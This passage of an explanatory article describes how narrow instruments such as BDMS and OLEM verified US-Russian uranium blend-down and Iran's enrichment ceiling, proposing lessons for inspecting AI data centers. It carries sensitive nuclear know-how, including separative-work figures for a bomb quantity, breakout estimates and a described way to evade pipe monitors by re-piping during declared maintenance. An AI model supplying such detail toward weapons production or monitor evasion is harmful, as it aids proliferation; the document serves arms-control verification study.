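# Enrichment and flow monitors that measure only agreed quantities, and what they suggest for AI data centers

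## Why a plant would admit a meter but not an open inspection

Nuclear and arms control agreements sometimes depend on a single fact about a secret plant, such as that weapons uranium is going into a mixing pipe or that an enrichment plant is making nothing stronger than reactor fuel. The inspecting party (the state or international body that checks the agreement) wants proof of that fact. The host (the state or company whose plant it is) may be willing to prove it but wants to keep everything else in the building secret. One solution is a narrow meter, an instrument that stays permanently in the plant and is allowed to report only a few agreed quantities.

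Two such instruments have worked in plants. From 1999, the United States used its Blend Down Monitoring System (BDMS) on pipes in Russia to check that Russia was diluting uranium from dismantled warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear agreements, installed its On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) in Iran's Natanz plant under the 2015 nuclear deal. The same conflict could arise over AI data centers, whose owners would also have secrets to keep from an inspector.

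### Uranium and centrifuges

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.71 percent uranium-235, the isotope that mainly sustains the chain reaction in reactors and uranium bombs. The two isotopes differ by three neutrons and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary purification does not separate them. Enrichment means raising the uranium-235 share. The term also refers to the share itself, which engineers call the "assay". Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium above the natural level but below 20 percent is low enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

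Enrichment plants handle uranium as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas with modest heating. A gas centrifuge spins this gas in a tall, thin-walled cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and fixed tubes draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Each machine enriches the uranium only a little. In an example from Whitaker (2019), *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for IAEA inspectors, one centrifuge takes natural uranium from 0.71 to 0.87 percent uranium-235. Plants therefore link centrifuges in a series of stages, called a cascade, and run many side by side within each stage because a single machine handles only about 0.02 grams of uranium a second. Whitaker's example needs 7,896 centrifuges in 11 stages to make 80 kilograms a day of uranium at 2.87 percent.

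The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade, and most of the enrichment effort is done by the time uranium is fit for a reactor. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) calculate that, in an idealized case, the IAEA's benchmark quantity for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) starting from natural uranium, but only 1,200 starting from 5 percent low-enriched uranium (LEU). They also estimate that a large commercial plant could make 17 such quantities a month if its operator re-piped one eighth of the capacity and had stored ten days' output of LEU. Inspectors who visit only occasionally could miss production on this scale.

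### What the host protects, and from whom

A visitor on an open inspection of a centrifuge plant would see the layout, which the host wants to hide, without learning the enrichment level that the agreement covers. All the centrifuges in a cascade are physically identical, as Whitaker points out, and nobody can tell by looking at one how enriched the gas inside it is or how fast the gas is moving.

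The layout matters because it reveals how well the centrifuges perform. In an ideal cascade, every stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the same factor. In Whitaker's example, that ratio is about 11.4 times higher in the product than in the waste stream, and 11 stages amount to 12 equal steps between the two, so each step must multiply the ratio by about 1.22. A single centrifuge makes one step up and one step down, so its separation factor is 1.22 squared, or about 1.5. An outsider could calculate this from only the number of stages and the two end enrichments. Real cascades depart from the ideal, so the calculation would give a useful estimate rather than an exact value.

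An engineer can calculate how much enrichment a centrifuge does in a year from its separation factor and its throughput, the amount of uranium it handles. Gas pressure in the pipes is one of the inputs for calculating throughput. A good performance figure gives clues to the centrifuge's workmanship and narrows down what its rotor is made of. Capacity grows in proportion to the rotor's length and climbs steeply with its speed, and the rotor material's strength relative to its weight limits that speed. Aluminum alloy and stainless steel rotors can exceed 350 meters a second at the rim, and rotors made of special steels or carbon fiber can go faster.

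Hosts may also want to hide their uranium's history. In *Energy from Bombs* (2004), the State Department adviser James Timbie gives the example of uranium-236, which does not occur in nature and forms only in reactors. Its presence in Soviet HEU meant that the Soviet Union had, years before, fed uranium from spent reactor fuel into its enrichment plants. Precise figures for such minor isotopes might let an analyst reconstruct more of that history. A 1994 protocol gave the United States the right to monitor only the concentration of uranium-235, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This protected the history only partly, because the diluted uranium ended up in America, where its buyers could analyze it.

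Foreign intelligence services are the most obvious audience for what an open inspection would reveal. Russia blended its HEU in closed cities, the isolated, restricted towns that had housed the most sensitive work of the Soviet weapons program. Both governments classified the shapes of their weapon components, and GAO describes an American proposal to shroud the parts so that US monitors could be present while Russian workers cut them into chips. Outside analysts already use what inspectors publish, along with other limited information, to assess Iran's program. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, for example, assesses the country's advanced centrifuges from public photographs, studies of the designs behind them, and reports by the IAEA and the United Nations.

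Commercial rivals are a second worry. In the Russian case, the American company that bought the LEU, USEC, was itself an enrichment firm. Its Kentucky plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs far more electricity than centrifuges, and Timbie describes how Washington was pressing the company to build something modern. The Russian blending sites also had working centrifuge plants, so a Russian manager could reasonably wonder what visiting American engineers might learn.

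Secrecy also serves the inspecting party, because a leaked centrifuge design can help a state that wants enrichment technology start another weapons program. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012), a group of governments that coordinates rules for nuclear exports, tells its members not to authorize transfers of enrichment plants or technology unless the recipient meets a list of criteria. The IAEA draws its inspectors from many countries, and its agreements address the risk of a leak. A UK government protocol (2024) restates the agency's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

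These worries led to disagreement over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, which delayed a standard IAEA approach to inspecting centrifuge plants by more than a decade (Walker 2017, *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*). Six technology holders, the IAEA and Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate) set up the Hexapartite project in 1980 to find a compromise. After two and a half years, they settled on a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls (Menzel 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

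In an American contribution to the same talks, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) examined instruments as a partial substitute for inspectors. They wrote that if technology transfer were no issue, inspectors would install or carry their own radiation monitors, and the operator would care only about interruptions to work. Because it was an issue, they considered stricter arrangements. In the strictest one for fixed monitors, the plant's own staff would install sealed instruments and replace faulty modules, while inspectors checked everything remotely. They added that no one, including any inspectorate, had experience with such an arrangement.

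### Two agreements

The United States and Russia signed the first agreement, the *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons*, on 18 February 1993. Russia was to convert about 500 tonnes of HEU, with an average enrichment of at least 90 percent, into LEU for power reactors, and the United States was to buy it. The plan was to convert at least 10 tonnes of HEU a year for five years and at least 30 tonnes a year after that. The two governments also had to agree on "transparency measures" covering the uranium from the time Russia made it available until it had become LEU. Either side could leave on 12 months' notice, but neither did. According to The Moscow Times' *Final Uranium Fuel From Russia Arrives in U.S* (2013), the final shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013, and the total was equivalent to about 20,000 warheads.

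Washington needed to know that the LEU was really diluted HEU. It had changed its trade rules and let Russia supply close to half the American market for reactor fuel, which hurt American uranium producers and enrichment workers. Timbie says buying newly made LEU would have brought no nonproliferation benefit. When USEC and its Russian counterpart proposed in 2000 to add some ordinary commercial LEU, the US government found even that addition hard to justify, though it was less than 5 percent of the main purchase. Russia, in turn, wanted assurance that America would use the uranium only for peaceful purposes, and it got rights to monitor American plants.

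Iran concluded the second agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran kept its enrichment program but accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stockpile. It also accepted a 15-year enrichment ceiling of 3.67 percent, which is within the range of ordinary reactor fuel. Iran agreed to continuous measurement at Natanz as well, but later withdrew its consent.

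The two agreements required proof of different things. For the enrichment ceiling, the IAEA needed to know whether the uranium leaving the cascades ever went above 3.67 percent, which can be determined from an enrichment reading on the right pipe without measuring flow. The United States needed to know where the product came from, which was harder to establish.

### The blending arithmetic

At a Russian blending plant, HEU gas flowed through one pipe and blendstock through another. The blendstock was uranium of about 1.5 percent enrichment, which Russia made for the purpose. The two pipes met at the blend point, and LEU left through a third. Timbie gives the annual quantities as 30 tonnes of HEU at 90 percent enrichment and 885 tonnes of blendstock, which make 915 tonnes of LEU at 4.4 percent.

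Blending neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the figures are easy to check. The HEU contains 30 × 0.90 = 27.0 tonnes of it and the blendstock 885 × 0.015 = 13.3 tonnes, for a total of 40.3 tonnes in 915 tonnes of uranium, or 4.4 percent. The last column of the table gives the annual amounts as fissile mass flow, the grams of uranium-235 passing through a pipe each second. The calculation is for steady operation all year, with the blending plants added together.

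| Pipe | Uranium per year | Enrichment | Uranium-235 per year | Fissile mass flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 30 t | 90% | 27.0 t | 0.86 g/s |
| Blendstock | 885 t | 1.5% | 13.3 t | 0.42 g/s |
| LEU product | 915 t | 4.4% | 40.3 t | 1.28 g/s |

Measuring the product alone would not have been enough, because Russia could have reached 4.4 percent by ordinary enrichment and kept its weapons uranium. This would not have taken much more work. Timbie estimates that making the blendstock, 885 tonnes a year at 1.5 percent, already took about 4 million separative work units a year, while the finished LEU represented about 5.5 million. The comparison is rough because the blendstock was made from depleted uranium, the leftovers of earlier enrichment.

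Readings on the two input pipes deal with this. If Russia had sent fresh LEU through the junction, the HEU pipe would have been empty or would have carried uranium of the wrong enrichment. Russia could also have substituted 20 percent uranium for weapons material. Blending about 143 tonnes of it with 772 tonnes of blendstock also gives 915 tonnes at 4.4 percent, so readings on the product pipe would have looked normal. An enrichment meter on the HEU pipe, however, would have shown 20 percent instead of 90.

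Enrichment readings also fix the proportions of the mix. Write H and B for the flows of HEU and blendstock, and e for the enrichment of each stream. Because the uranium-235 has to balance,

B / H = (e_HEU − e_product) / (e_product − e_blendstock) = (90 − 4.4) / (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 29.5

which matches 885 divided by 30. Three enrichments give the recipe but not the quantity, since a trickle of gas and a full year's production look the same. For the quantity the inspecting party needs a flow reading. In principle one pipe would do, and flow readings on all three allow a cross-check, because the uranium-235 entering the junction each second must equal the uranium-235 leaving it.

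Enrichment and flow measurements on three pipes are enough to determine whether Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium, and how much. The calculation doesn't require the number or speed of the centrifuges nearby, the minor isotopes in the gas, or the shape of the warhead parts that the uranium came from.

### What the inspecting party gives up

A narrow meter measures little beyond the pipe it is mounted on. Gordon and colleagues listed things an inspector inside a process building might find, including undeclared feed stations, stores of unrecorded waste and changes to the cascades. A gauge on a product pipe could miss all of them. Goldston and colleagues describe a simple way to evade pipe monitors, in which the operator announces that part of the plant is down for maintenance, then re-pipes it while the gauges have nothing to measure. They propose adding other tools, such as remotely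 monitored seals on key pipe connections and short-notice visits when something looks wrong. The continuous monitoring equipment at the Russian plants had a different limit. American officials told GAO that it could not establish that the HEU had come from a weapon.

Visits also left gaps. American monitors could visit most of the Russian plants up to six times a year, for at most five days, after giving 30 working days' notice. At the Ural plant in Novouralsk they had a permanent office and daily access to the blending area, yet Russian technicians took only 11 samples from the blend point for them between February 1996 and October 1998. Each sample showed only what was in the pipes at that moment. Continuous monitoring equipment could cover the months in between, and Russia accepted it in 1996 as part of a package tied to a $100 million advance payment.

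How good this bargain is depends on the instruments, why hosts agree to them, and what happens when a host stops agreeing, as Iran did. The instruments must measure the enrichment and flow of gas in a closed pipe without disturbing it, and their readings must not let the inspecting party calculate what the host is hiding. For AI, the first question is whether a data center has any quantity comparable to uranium-235 in a pipe, one that a simple instrument can measure, that provides the information an agreement requires, and that reveals little about the models and chips inside.

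## Measuring enrichment from outside the pipe

Inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium gas without opening the pipe, because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays that pass through metal. Counting the gamma rays shows how much uranium-235 is in front of the detector. Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, so inspectors also need to know the total amount of uranium. Instruments differ mainly in how they get that total, and the method determines what the host has to disclose.

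### The gamma ray from uranium-235

Uranium-235 is weakly radioactive, and about 57% of its decays produce a gamma ray with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). One gram emits about 46,000 of these gamma rays a second. Uranium-238 has no comparable gamma ray at that energy. The usual detector is a sodium iodide crystal, which flashes when a gamma ray strikes it, more brightly for higher energies. Electronics sort the flashes by energy and count those near 186 keV. An opening in the lead shielding around the crystal, called a collimator, limits the detector's view to a short stretch of pipe.

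UF6 gas in an enrichment plant is so thin that it absorbs few of its own gamma rays. Twice as many uranium-235 atoms therefore give twice the count, whether the gas is twice as dense or twice as enriched:

R = kρE, and so E = R / (kρ)

Here R is the number of counts per second from the gas, ρ is the gas density, E is the enrichment, and k is a constant for the particular pipe and detector. Test measurements in *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) follow this rule closely. Natural uranium at 42.2 Torr gave 11.5 counts per second, and uranium enriched to 6 percent gave 94.1 at 41.0 Torr. (One Torr is 1/760 of normal atmospheric pressure.) Corrected for the difference in pressure, the second count rate is 8.42 times the first, and the enrichment is 8.45 times as high.

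The constant k has to be calibrated on a matching pipe. *Benchmark Gamma Spectroscopy Measurements of UF6 in an Aluminum Pipe* (March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues, 2009) found that one count per second on its detector meant 0.62 grams of uranium-235 per cubic meter of gas in a 4-inch pipe, but 1.51 grams in an 8-inch pipe.

Even a perfectly calibrated gamma-ray counter does not measure the density of the gas. At the same temperature, gas at 4 percent enrichment and 40 Torr contains as much uranium-235 per liter as gas at 20 percent and 8 Torr, so the counter alone could not distinguish reactor fuel from HEU at a lower pressure.

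This difficulty is specific to gas. A thick piece of solid uranium absorbs the gamma rays from its own interior, so the detector responds only to a surface layer, and the count depends mainly on enrichment. Starting in 1997, American monitors in Russia used portable sodium iodide detectors to check containers of HEU, taking 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024).

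Liquid UF6 is also convenient because its density hardly varies. *A Continuous In-Line Monitor for UF6 Enrichment* (Reilly, Martin and colleagues, 1974) describes an early monitor that made use of this, an instrument from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, at a gaseous diffusion plant in Piketon, Ohio. Liquid UF6 flowed through a chamber of fixed volume on its way into product cylinders, and the gamma-ray count gave its enrichment with a relative error within 0.5 percent. A neutron detector could also measure uranium-234, a minor natural isotope.

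The plant's operator used this monitor to control its own process and to keep HEU out of cylinders meant for LEU. If the enrichment left a preset range, the monitor raised an alarm and could close a valve. Reilly and colleagues calibrated it with the plant's own laboratory analyses, so an inspecting party that doubted the operator would have to calibrate it in some other way.

### Density from a second source of radiation

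The BDMS enrichment monitor, which Los Alamos developed, makes its own measurement of gas density. A small radioactive source sends gamma rays through the pipe to a detector. The source is either cobalt-57, which emits at 122 keV, or americium-241, which emits at 60 keV (Benton, Decman and Leich, *Transparency*, 2005). Uranium strongly absorbs gamma rays at these energies, so denser gas lets fewer through.

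Let I₀ be the count rate through the empty pipe and I the rate through the same pipe with gas in it. Then

I = I₀ × e^(−μρx), and so ρ = ln(I₀ / I) / (μx)

where x is the distance the beam travels through the gas and μ expresses how strongly UF6 absorbs gamma rays of that energy. Putting this density into the first equation gives

E = (μx / k) × R / ln(I₀ / I)

The quantities in the first bracket are fixed for a given pipe and source, so engineers combine them into one calibration constant. The monitor then needs only its two count rates, so the host does not have to declare a pressure or a temperature.

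I₀ is the difficult quantity. For 60-keV gamma rays, UF6 has a μ of about 4.8 square centimeters per gram, so in a pipe 10 centimeters across, gas at 0.94 grams per liter (a realistic density for the high-pressure end of an enrichment plant) removes only a little over 4 percent of the beam. A 1 percent error in I₀ would then change the calculated density by more than 20 percent.

The pipe wall usually absorbs far more of the beam than the gas does, and its thickness varies. *From the Lab to the Real World* (Lombardi, 2012), a Los Alamos dissertation on the errors in such measurements, gives a typical tolerance of ±0.4 millimeters for a wall 4 millimeters thick. In an aluminum pipe, an extra 0.4 millimeters on each side would weaken a 60-keV beam by about 6 percent, more than the gas in the example absorbs. A value of I₀ from a similar pipe in a laboratory could therefore be badly wrong.

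The BDMS avoids this by measuring the actual pipe while it is empty, which may be impossible at a running enrichment plant. Lombardi proposes using an X-ray tube and filters to produce beams at two energies that UF6 absorbs almost equally but aluminum does not. The effect of the gas cancels out in the ratio of the two readings, so the ratio gives the thickness of the wall. An X-ray tube should also last for decades, while radioactive sources decay. Cobalt-57 loses half its strength in about nine months.

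Benton and colleagues write that the United States installed the BDMS at Novouralsk in 1999, at Zelenogorsk in 2003 and at Seversk in October 2004. From then on it covered all the blending under the purchase agreement. It measured enrichment on all three pipes at each blend point.

The IAEA had a similar task in the United States, which blended surplus HEU at the Piketon plant, usually called Portsmouth, and opened the operation to inspection. Its instrument there, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, also contained cobalt-57 but used it differently. Close, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Operating Procedures for the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor*, explain that the 122-keV gamma rays made the uranium in the gas emit X-rays of its own, at 98.4 keV. Both isotopes emit these X-rays, so their number shows the total amount of uranium. The enrichment is then

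E = K × (R − C) / X

where X is the X-ray count rate, adjusted for the strength of the source, K is a calibration constant, and C is a correction for uranium stuck to the pipe.

Inspectors needed a germanium detector to separate the X-rays from other radiation. Germanium detectors have much finer energy resolution than sodium iodide ones but work only when very cold, and this one needed 16 hours of cooling before use. A measurement took about 30 minutes on the 8-inch HEU pipe and two hours on the 3-inch LEU pipe, and inspectors moved the detector between them by hand. They used it on announced and unannounced visits from December 1997 to October 1998, according to the Los Alamos report *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. It measured enrichment during each visit but not between visits.

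### Density from pressure and temperature

OLEM has no radioactive source. Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner, in *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, describe the design from Oak Ridge, another American national laboratory. A shielded sodium iodide detector counts gamma rays, and the density comes from the pressure and temperature of the gas:

ρ = PM / (R_g T)

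P is the pressure, T the absolute temperature, R_g the universal gas constant, and M the mass of one mole of UF6, 352 grams. At 50 Torr (6,666 pascals) and 300 kelvin, the gas density is 0.94 grams per liter. Small errors in pressure or temperature affect the enrichment result much less than small errors in I₀. Misreading the pressure by 1 percent, or the temperature by 3 kelvin, changes the result by about 1 percent.

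The temperature sensors sit on the outside of the pipe under insulation. To measure pressure, the IAEA can use its own sensor or attach a device that shares the signal from the operator's gauge, as *Monte Carlo Uncertainty Quantification for an Unattended Enrichment Monitor* (2016) also describes. Inspectors who share the gauge depend on the host for an accurate reading. If the gauge read twice the true pressure, the calculated density would double, and gas at 20 percent enrichment would appear to be at 10 percent. Inspectors therefore need to authenticate the shared signal.

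Hosts have reason to protect pressure data too, but OLEM's position in the plant reduces this problem. Gas leaves the cascades at a few Torr, and a pump then compresses it to around 40 Torr for collection. Unlike the IAEA's earlier monitors, which sat before the pump, OLEM sits after it, where the denser gas gives a stronger signal and operators have fewer proprietary concerns about a pressure reading (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016, *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*). Staff can also install and service it without entering the cascade halls (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016, *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*).

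OLEM sits on a pipe fed by several cascades, so it would not directly detect an operator who isolated one of them and used it to make HEU, as Younkin and colleagues acknowledge. An instrument on each cascade's own pipe would cover more of the plant, but it would measure gas at a lower pressure and sit closer to what the operator wants to hide.

March-Leuba and colleagues tested OLEM in August 2014 on a loop of UF6 at Oak Ridge. They used gas at five enrichments, from 0.71 to 93.7 percent, and at pressures between about 6 and 57 Torr. The detector recorded a spectrum every 10 minutes. To find the calibration constant, they used the 4.62 percent gas, which they had measured at seven pressures. When they counted everything between 165 and 220 keV, the result was

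E = 0.295 × R / ρ

with E in percent, ρ in grams per liter, R in counts per second after subtraction of the background, and an uncertainty of about 2 percent in the constant. For example, 15 counts a second from gas at 0.94 grams per liter would mean an enrichment of 4.7 percent.

They concluded that the constant was consistent across all five enrichments, but their published counts and densities support this only to within several percent. Applying the formula gives 94 to 95 percent for the 93.7 percent gas and about 5.6 percent for the 6 percent gas at its highest pressure. A second method, which first removes the background beneath the 186-keV peak, gives the correct value for the 6 percent gas but an impossible 100 percent for the HEU. Part of the error came from the pressure, which they knew only to about 1 Torr, a sizable share of the 6 to 15 Torr they used for the HEU. Measurements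 with errors of this size could still distinguish reactor fuel from weapons uranium, but the errors would matter for uranium-235 accounting.

A trial in a working plant went better. In August 2011, a Los Alamos team installed a related monitor at the Capenhurst plant in England, owned by the European enrichment company Urenco. It also combined gamma-ray counts with a pressure reading that the plant supplied. Lombardi reports errors well below 1 percent over about two months, which at 4 percent enrichment means well below 0.04 percentage points. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012), a joint presentation by Los Alamos and Urenco, gives a similar figure for normal operation but adds that some readings jumped by about 2 percent, possibly because of clock errors.

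### Uranium on the pipe wall

All these calculations assume that the gamma rays come from the gas. But UF6 reacts with moisture and the pipe's metal, leaving solid uranium compounds on the wall. These deposits form most readily near valves and bends, where air can leak in. Uranium-235 emits the same 186-keV gamma ray in the deposits as in the gas, so no choice of energy window can separate the two signals.

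Smith and colleagues treat deposits on the pipe wall as the main difficulty in continuous enrichment measurement. They cite earlier measurements at a working centrifuge plant, where deposits grew by about 90 micrograms per square centimeter a year at first and by about 50 later. The thickest deposit was about 650 micrograms per square centimeter. For their computer model, they assumed up to 1,000, which is a film less than two thousandths of a millimeter thick. The gas is so thin that even this film affects the measurement. With gas and deposit both at 3 percent enrichment and a pressure of 40 Torr, the model gives about 35 counts a second, of which about 10 come from the wall. A monitor that ignored the deposit would read 4.2 percent, which would wrongly indicate a violation under an agreement with Iran's ceiling of 3.67 percent.

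The equation therefore needs a term B for the background, which includes the deposit and any radiation from the surrounding room:

E = (R − B) / (kρ)

OLEM finds B using pressure changes that happen anyway. Many plants collect UF6 by freezing it inside a chilled cylinder. When staff connect an empty cylinder, the pressure in the pipe drops, then climbs again as the cylinder fills. In Smith and colleagues' model, the pressure rises from 10 to 50 Torr over ten hours. The gas signal rises with the pressure, while the wall signal stays the same.

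In the 3 percent example, 25 of the 35 counts at 40 Torr come from the gas. At 10 Torr and the same temperature, the gas would contribute a quarter as many, 6.25, for a total of 16.25. The inspector knows only the two totals. They differ by 18.75 counts over 30 Torr, or 0.625 counts per Torr, so a straight line through them reaches 10 counts at zero pressure, which is the background. The slope of the line gives the enrichment. OLEM's software does the same with many 10-minute measurements, but plots the counts against density instead of pressure to account for temperature as well.

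March-Leuba and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for gas enriched to 5 percent. The background jumped in one case and rose and fell in another. The average results were between 4.98 and 5.01 percent. Random variation also limits precision. At 35 counts a second, a detector records 21,000 gamma rays in ten minutes, with a typical random error of about 145. About 15,000 of them come from the gas, so even with a perfectly known background, a single ten-minute reading would be uncertain by about 1 percent of its value. Averaging over two hours would reduce this to about 0.3 percent.

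The method works only if the pressure varies while the enrichment and the deposit stay the same. If the pressure is steady, no line can be drawn, and OLEM's software offers another route. Someone enters the enrichment that the operator has declared, and the software works backward to the background:

B = R − kρE

This makes the meter much less independent of the operator. Suppose the operator declares 3 percent but the gas is at 5 percent. The software would attribute the extra counts to the wall, and later readings at the same density would be 2 percentage points too low. Smith and colleagues suggest using the operator's laboratory results only for occasional checks, or where no other method works.

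They also consider methods that do not depend on pressure. Inspectors could rotate a slit in front of the detector. The gas fills the pipe while the deposit only lines it, so turning the slit changes the two signals by different amounts. The Portsmouth monitor had such a slit, but its users instead measured the deposit separately and subtracted its signal. On OLEM, a rotating slit would add weight and require regular visits. Inspectors could also measure a 63-keV gamma ray from thorium-234, a decay product of uranium-238 that builds up in the deposit. This would show the deposit growing but would not directly give its uranium-235 content.

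A newer instrument takes both views at once. The UF6 gas enrichment sensor (UGES), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has an array of detectors behind two different collimators. If G is the signal from the gas and D the signal from the deposit, the two views give

R₁ = a₁G + b₁D and R₂ = a₂G + b₂D

Once calibration has supplied the four constants, the two equations give G and D at any moment, with no need for the pressure to change. Calculating the enrichment from G also requires the gas's density. According to Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026), the prototype weighs less than 30 pounds, about half as much as OLEM, and should be faster, cheaper and more precise. In January 2026, the laboratory expected to test it within months at an IAEA center in the United Kingdom, and to try it in a plant afterward.

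### A yes-or-no answer or a number

The IAEA once asked for less precision than this. After the Hexapartite talks on inspecting centrifuge plants, American and British laboratories worked on instruments that only had to determine whether the gas in a pipe was above or below the HEU threshold of 20 percent. Close, Strittmatter and colleagues (1985), in *Measurement of the Enrichment of Uranium in the Pipework*, expected an inspector to need about 30 minutes, including setup. On a pipe carrying ordinary reactor-grade uranium, such an instrument could misread the enrichment by half its true value and still correctly place the gas below the threshold.

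The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), which Britain developed for the IAEA, made the same test continuously on the low-pressure pipes near the cascades. A sodium iodide or similar low-resolution detector counted the 186-keV gamma rays, and a cadmium-109 source on the pipe supplied 22-keV X-rays to measure how much gas was present. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994), written by Urenco staff, describes trials at the company's plants. A prototype was installed on pipes at Capenhurst in 1989, and a version with eight detectors, one for each of eight cascades, followed in July 1992.

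CEMO was meant to report whether it had confirmed LEU, and later writers often describe it as a yes-or-no device. But the development model derived that answer from detailed measurements, which it kept. It calculated, displayed and logged the amount of uranium-235, the gas pressure and the enrichment, along with an upper limit three standard deviations above the enrichment reading. It also showed when a cascade was off-line and for how long. All this was in a cabinet that inspectors could seal and open. It is unclear from Urenco's account what data the IAEA took from later units.

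Baker and colleagues supported the yes-or-no test, and their stated concern was false alarms. If the monitor failed to confirm LEU when the plant was making only LEU, the operator and the inspectors would have to spend considerable effort finding out why, and the plant would come under unwarranted suspicion. The wide gap between 4 and 20 percent made false alarms unlikely. They also liked that CEMO needed only a short length of straight pipe, a small cabinet and a reliable power supply. Pressure readings so close to the cascades were sensitive, so a yes-or-no answer would also have helped protect secrets, though they did not give this as a reason for wanting one.

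It is less clear whether CEMO could have done more. Baker and colleagues called its enrichment readings extremely accurate under normal conditions. But 18 years later, Lombardi wrote that it could only distinguish LEU from HEU, because it was calibrated on a laboratory pipe whose wall might differ from that of the pipe in the plant. Deposits also interfered with the readings. On one Capenhurst cascade, the signal from the deposit was more than twice the signal from the gas, and the calibration had to be changed after the cascade started up. A yes-or-no test at 20 percent could still work despite such problems, at least once someone had noticed and corrected the worst of them.

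A limit closer to normal production leaves much less room for measurement error. Suppose a plant makes 3.5 percent uranium under a ceiling of 3.67 percent, and inspectors want a margin of three standard deviations against false alarms, as in CEMO. The measurement's standard deviation can then be at most about 0.06 percentage points, or 1.6 percent of the reading. The inspecting party could still receive only a yes or a no, but the instrument would have to measure almost as well as OLEM is meant to.

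Another reason the IAEA wanted numbers is that it also looks for plants that divert uranium or secretly make extra LEU, neither of which has to raise the enrichment. Enrichment figures for the feed, product and waste pipes, combined with weights or flow readings, let inspectors check whether the uranium-235 entering a plant matches what leaves it. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014) list this check as a design goal in *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*. The design drew on experience with both CEMO and the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor. The IAEA first used OLEM in 2016, at Natanz.

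| Instrument | How it finds the amount of uranium | What it reports | What it needs from the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos monitor, 1974 | Liquid UF6 in a fixed volume | Enrichment every 2 to 10 minutes, with alarms | Laboratory analyses for calibration |
| CEMO, trials from 1989 | Absorption of 22-keV X-rays | LEU confirmed or not; enrichment and pressure in its log | Power, and a pipe with tolerable deposits |
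| Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, Portsmouth, 1997–98 | X-rays from the uranium itself | Enrichment during each visit | Access to the pipes, and a separate deposit measurement |
| BDMS enrichment monitor, 1999 | Absorption of 60- or 122-keV gamma rays | Continuous enrichment on three pipes | A measurement on the empty pipe |
| OLEM, 2016 | Pressure and temperature | Continuous enrichment | A pressure signal or room for a sensor, and regular pressure changes |

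None of these instruments measures how fast the gas is moving, which the United States also needed to know in Russia.

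## Measuring flow and tracing uranium through the blend point

The United States and Russia wanted monitoring equipment that would fit onto the existing pipes without cutting them. Mastal, Benton and Glaser (1999), in *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement*, write that this requirement made radioactive sources necessary. Oak Ridge developed the Fissile Mass Flow Monitor, which completes the BDMS, to measure flow. It uses neutrons to split a tiny fraction of the uranium-235 in the passing gas, then times how long the resulting radioactive fragments take to reach a detector downstream.

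### Splitting uranium inside the pipe

The neutrons come from californium-252, an artificial isotope whose nuclei sometimes split on their own. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) describes the version for the Zelenogorsk plant. Four small capsules surround each pipe. Each contains 3 micrograms of californium, and together they emit about 26 million neutrons a second. A block of polyethylene slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Slow neutrons almost never split uranium-238, so the monitor measures uranium-235 rather than total uranium.

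Each split nucleus leaves two fragments, which fly apart at high speed. In gas this thin, some fragments reach the pipe wall and stick there, while the gas stops the rest and carries them along. The fragments are radioactive and keep emitting gamma rays for seconds or minutes. Farther down the pipe, four detectors count these delayed gamma rays. The electronics discard energies below 300 keV, which excludes the 186-keV gamma rays from uranium-235. The fragments also emit delayed neutrons, but the gamma rays are about 400 times as numerous, according to March-Leuba, Powell and colleagues (1999), in *The Blend Down Monitoring System Demonstration at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant*.

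A steady supply of neutrons would produce a steady signal, with nothing to time. The monitor therefore has a moving shutter, a cylinder with a lining that absorbs neutrons and a gap in the lining that lets them through. A motor slides it back and forth, so the fragments enter the gas in bursts. If a burst reaches detectors 3 meters away after 6 seconds, the gas is moving at 0.5 meters a second. The size of the burst shows how much uranium-235 there is in each meter of pipe. Multiplying the two gives the fissile mass flow:

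w = u × C

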